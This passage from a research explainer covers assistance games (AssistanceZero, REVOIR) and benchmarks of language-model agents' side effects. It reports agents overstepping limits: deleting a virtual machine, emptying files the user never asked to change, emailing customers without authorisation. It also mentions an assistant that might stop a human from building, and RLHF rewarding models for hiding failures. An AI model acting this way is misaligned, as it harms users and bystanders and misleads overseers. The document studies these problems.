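The planner still has to choose the robot's response to each possible human action. With three options per player, there are 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans. A third ingredient raises the number of three-step plans to about 4.4 trillion. A planner can discard most of these, but the growth in their number helps explain why both planners handled extra ingredients much worse than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard planner had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. For larger games, Malik and colleagues combined their method with random sampling, which gives approximate solutions.

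These solutions work best when the human teaches the robot. In a version with four recipes, the team made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated human chose informative actions. When the simulated human acted as if alone, the rate was about 70% for a rational human and 40% for a noisy one. A small pilot study gave some encouraging evidence that real people teach a robot this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

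### Building houses in Minecraft

The largest assistance game covered here has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) bases it on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and the finished house is θ. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Both players gain a point for each block either places or breaks correctly and lose one for each mistake.

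The assistant uses a neural network that takes the game so far as input and estimates the probability of each block type at each position. This takes 11,000 numbers and avoids listing the possible houses. Because the score is a sum over blocks, these probabilities are enough to estimate the average value of placing or breaking a block.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The assistant had to learn to guess which house the human was building and to act on the guess at the same time. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several versions built only 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human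 from building so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal and actions from choosing the assistant's own actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. Searching ahead requires knowing what each move leads to, but here the reward depends on the hidden house and the next state depends on what the human does. The network therefore predicts the house and the human's actions, along with which of the assistant's actions look promising and how many points remain to be won. The search uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations, and the network learns from the results. With the same simulated human as PPO, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 block actions instead of 200. The assistant did just as well without the search after training.

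The simulated human also had to behave like a real one. After five minutes, real people had built 42% of their house on average. Simulated humans trained purely to maximise reward had built 96% or 97%, and those trained purely to imitate people had built 13% to 18%. Those that combined imitation with search had built 40% to 44%, and the main comparison used a model of this kind. Its training data came from only five people, recorded over 18 sessions. Because the model stays fixed while the assistant learns, AssistanceZero finds a good response to one kind of human, whereas the cooking planner works out how both players should behave.

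The main comparison was with two other assistants, whose training was modelled on that of language models. One learned to predict what the human would do next. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

| Assistant | Human's block actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 2% |
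| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real users also preferred AssistanceZero to the fine-tuned assistant. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the user broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

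Laidlaw and colleagues did not report a separate measure of side effects, and their game allows few. The reward covers every block, so the assistant loses a point for damaging anything. A player can also repair most mistakes with one more action. A house with a vase that was left out of the reward, or that nobody could replace, would be a harder test. The result shows that an assistant can act usefully while uncertain about an enormous number of possible goals, but not that it would notice harm outside those goals.

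### How good can an efficient algorithm be?

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee about how close it gets to the best possible play. The 63% guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, described earlier, covers only a simpler game, in which the human and the assistant each act once per round. The researchers state it in terms of assistance regret over T rounds:

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

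With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, their algorithms keep this regret below a bound that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks as the game goes on, but making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human name a whole policy for the assistant, the regret grows roughly as √T, and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds.

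The figure of 63% comes from the structure of the game. The assistant's policy is like a menu with one response for each human action, and the human picks the entry that best suits their current preference. With ten human actions and five responses, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible menus. Adding an entry never makes a menu worse, but it helps less if the menu already has good entries. This property, called submodularity, allows efficient algorithms to get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best menu's value without checking every menu.

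No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, and most computer scientists expect that they are not. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. RP contains the NP problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, though it may sometimes wrongly answer no.

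This guarantee covers average reward, so it offers limited protection against damage. If the best fixed pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches about 0.57, and the 0.33 shortfall could be entirely due to harm. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer tasks and assistants with their own private information as open problems.

### What language-model agents damage

Language-model agents already work in environments much larger than these games. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gave models access to more than 18,000 tools for running a simulated software company, including nearly 17,000 for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. During the Azure tasks, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion. The researchers mention this as a warning about giving agents unrestricted access, but they scored agents only on whether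 they completed the Azure tasks and did not measure how often such mistakes happened.

Newer models still cause damage while completing their tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 150 coding tasks. In one, the user asks for a script that adds one file's contents to another and renumbers the lines. The script must not add the same text again if run twice. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. One program checks whether the agent completed the task, and another checks for the specific damage.

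On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. The share of tasks completed with the damage was 51% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 54% for GPT-5.5-Pro, 56% for Claude Opus 5 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage in ordinary coding. To build the benchmark, a model kept making small changes to a task until another agent both completed it and caused damage, and Chen and colleagues then selected the best 150 of 1,046 such tasks. But all four tested models were stronger than the ones used to build the benchmark, so greater ability had not removed the problem. The rates may also leave out some damage, because each program checks for only one kind.

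How often agents cause side effects depends on a task's setting as well as its wording. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 21% to 22% of runs when the email, event or ticket belonged to a series or had related records in another tool, compared with 9% to 11% in other settings. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, the agent affected somebody outside the user's workspace, for example by emailing a customer.

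*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users noticed damage immediately in 83% of the reports that included this information, noticed it later in 10%, and were still unaware of it in 8%. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, since people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

### Training agents on what their tools change

One response is to tell agents more about their tools. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool in a simulated office by its effect. The labels distinguish calculating, reading information, making a change the agent can correct later, and making a change it cannot undo. Sending an email belongs in the last group because the recipients may already have read it. Before any irreversible action, the agent is supposed to propose it and wait for the user to confirm.

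Training on worked examples was very effective for familiar tools. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training, it took none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

However, no version of the model learned to ask which contact a user meant. In some tasks, the user gave a first name that two contacts shared. The original model and every trained version failed all of these tasks, although their instructions told them to ask when information was missing. Guessing counted as a failure even when the guess was correct, but many guesses were wrong. One trained version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. None of its training examples had rewarded asking in this situation.

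The habit of confirming also transferred poorly to new tools. In 547 online-shopping tasks, the original model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation seven times. The main trained version did so 24 times, even though it completed more tasks. It had apparently learned to confirm before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tool names in training only reduced the number to 19. Another version acted without confirmation five times, but its task completion rate was about 17 percentage points lower than that of a comparable version trained without examples of mistakes.

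A general rule to confirm before acting can reduce side effects, but agents then complete fewer tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested such a rule with three models on 115 tasks. The rule cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a preview of each change lowered task completion by less, but it significantly reduced unauthorised changes in only one of the models.

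### Deciding when a question is worth asking

An assistance game gives a more selective rule: ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the trouble of giving it. Standard solvers cannot apply this rule to conversations, because neither the possible goals nor the possible messages can be listed. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use language models to approximate it. Their method, REVOIR, has three steps:

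1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores serve as the agent's belief.
2. The agent simulates how the user would answer a question in each case and estimates how much better it could then do the task.
3. It asks if this gives a better expected result than acting immediately, after subtracting the user's time and effort.

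Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household planning with simulated users. It satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer clarifying questions when set to reason for longer.

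REVOIR also accounts for users who correct mistakes afterwards, which can make it better to act before asking. Suppose an assistant has to summarise one of two reports, and the user is equally likely to want either. The right summary is worth 1 point, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. Asking first scores 0.9. Acting first scores 0.95 on average, because a correction is needed only half the time, so the assistant should start without asking.

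Now suppose the assistant has to email one of the reports to a client, and sending the wrong one would reveal confidential figures, a loss of 5 points that no correction can undo. Acting first now averages −1.55 points, so the assistant should ask. But it will do so only if its estimate of the user's reward includes the leak. In REVOIR, a language model estimates how well each action serves the user, and the designer or user sets the penalties for questions and wrong actions. If neither the estimate nor the penalties account for the leak, the assistant will again act first.

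Other methods train the agent to ask questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer shifts the model's belief towards the user's true goal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes details from a request and trains an assistant to work out what the user wanted by questioning a simulated user, who may lose patience. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that an answer may reduce uncertainty without being relevant to the task. An agent about to delete a folder needs to know whether there is a backup, and asking which font the user prefers would tell it something about the user without helping it decide whether to delete the folder.

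### Human feedback or an assistance game?

Developers usually train language models with RLHF, which differs from an assistance game in how it treats the reward:

| | RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | The model learns to maximise a single estimate | The assistant plans with a belief about many possible rewards |
| When learning about the reward stops | Usually before people start using the model | When the task ends or further evidence would make no difference |
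| Reason to ask a question | Raters must prefer the question to an immediate answer | The answer can improve later actions |

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages models from asking questions because it rewards them for one reply at a time. RLHF can also reward a model for hiding a failure, as described earlier.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. A model trained with RLHF can still infer what a user wants during a conversation, and REVOIR adds assistance-game reasoning to existing language models without retraining them. AssistanceZero can also keep its network's weights fixed after training and update only its estimate of the house as it observes the user building.

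The Minecraft experiment also does not compare the two directly. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was better than stepping up. Their results therefore show an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which is only the first stage of the usual RLHF process.

They also outline how developers could train a language model in an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be θ. One language model would play a user who knows the description, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could instead be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user had not noticed.

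Whether this prevented side effects would depend on what the tests covered. In the file-merging task from VeriHarm-Bench, the original test checks only the first file. An agent trained on that test alone would have no reason to avoid damaging the second file, however uncertain it was about the user's goal. Adding the damage check to the hidden tests would give it a reason, but someone would have to anticipate the damage first.

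### What developers' rules say about other people

Developers also publish written rules for their models, and some of these rules cover people other than the user. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as one of its goals, and acknowledges that its goals can conflict.

In the October version, OpenAI (2025) treats an agent's mistakes separately from harmful instructions. To limit the effects of mistakes, a model should control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. It should follow instructions from users and developers unless the request is of a type that it must refuse or for which it may give only a safe form of help.

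These categories can protect bystanders from the dangers they name, but they are less useful for smaller harms, such as an agent taking a colleague's meeting slot to make room for its user's appointment. The general instruction to control side effects still applies, but it doesn't specify how much inconvenience to the colleague would outweigh the benefit to the user. Anthropic's guidance for Claude likewise leaves the model to judge how much weight to give each harm.

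In 2026, OpenAI described the core of its rules as a "chain of command", which settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The chain of command doesn't cover people who give the agent no instructions, such as someone who receives somebody else's confidential report or the person whose figures are in it. Their protection depends on the rules about harm and side effects.
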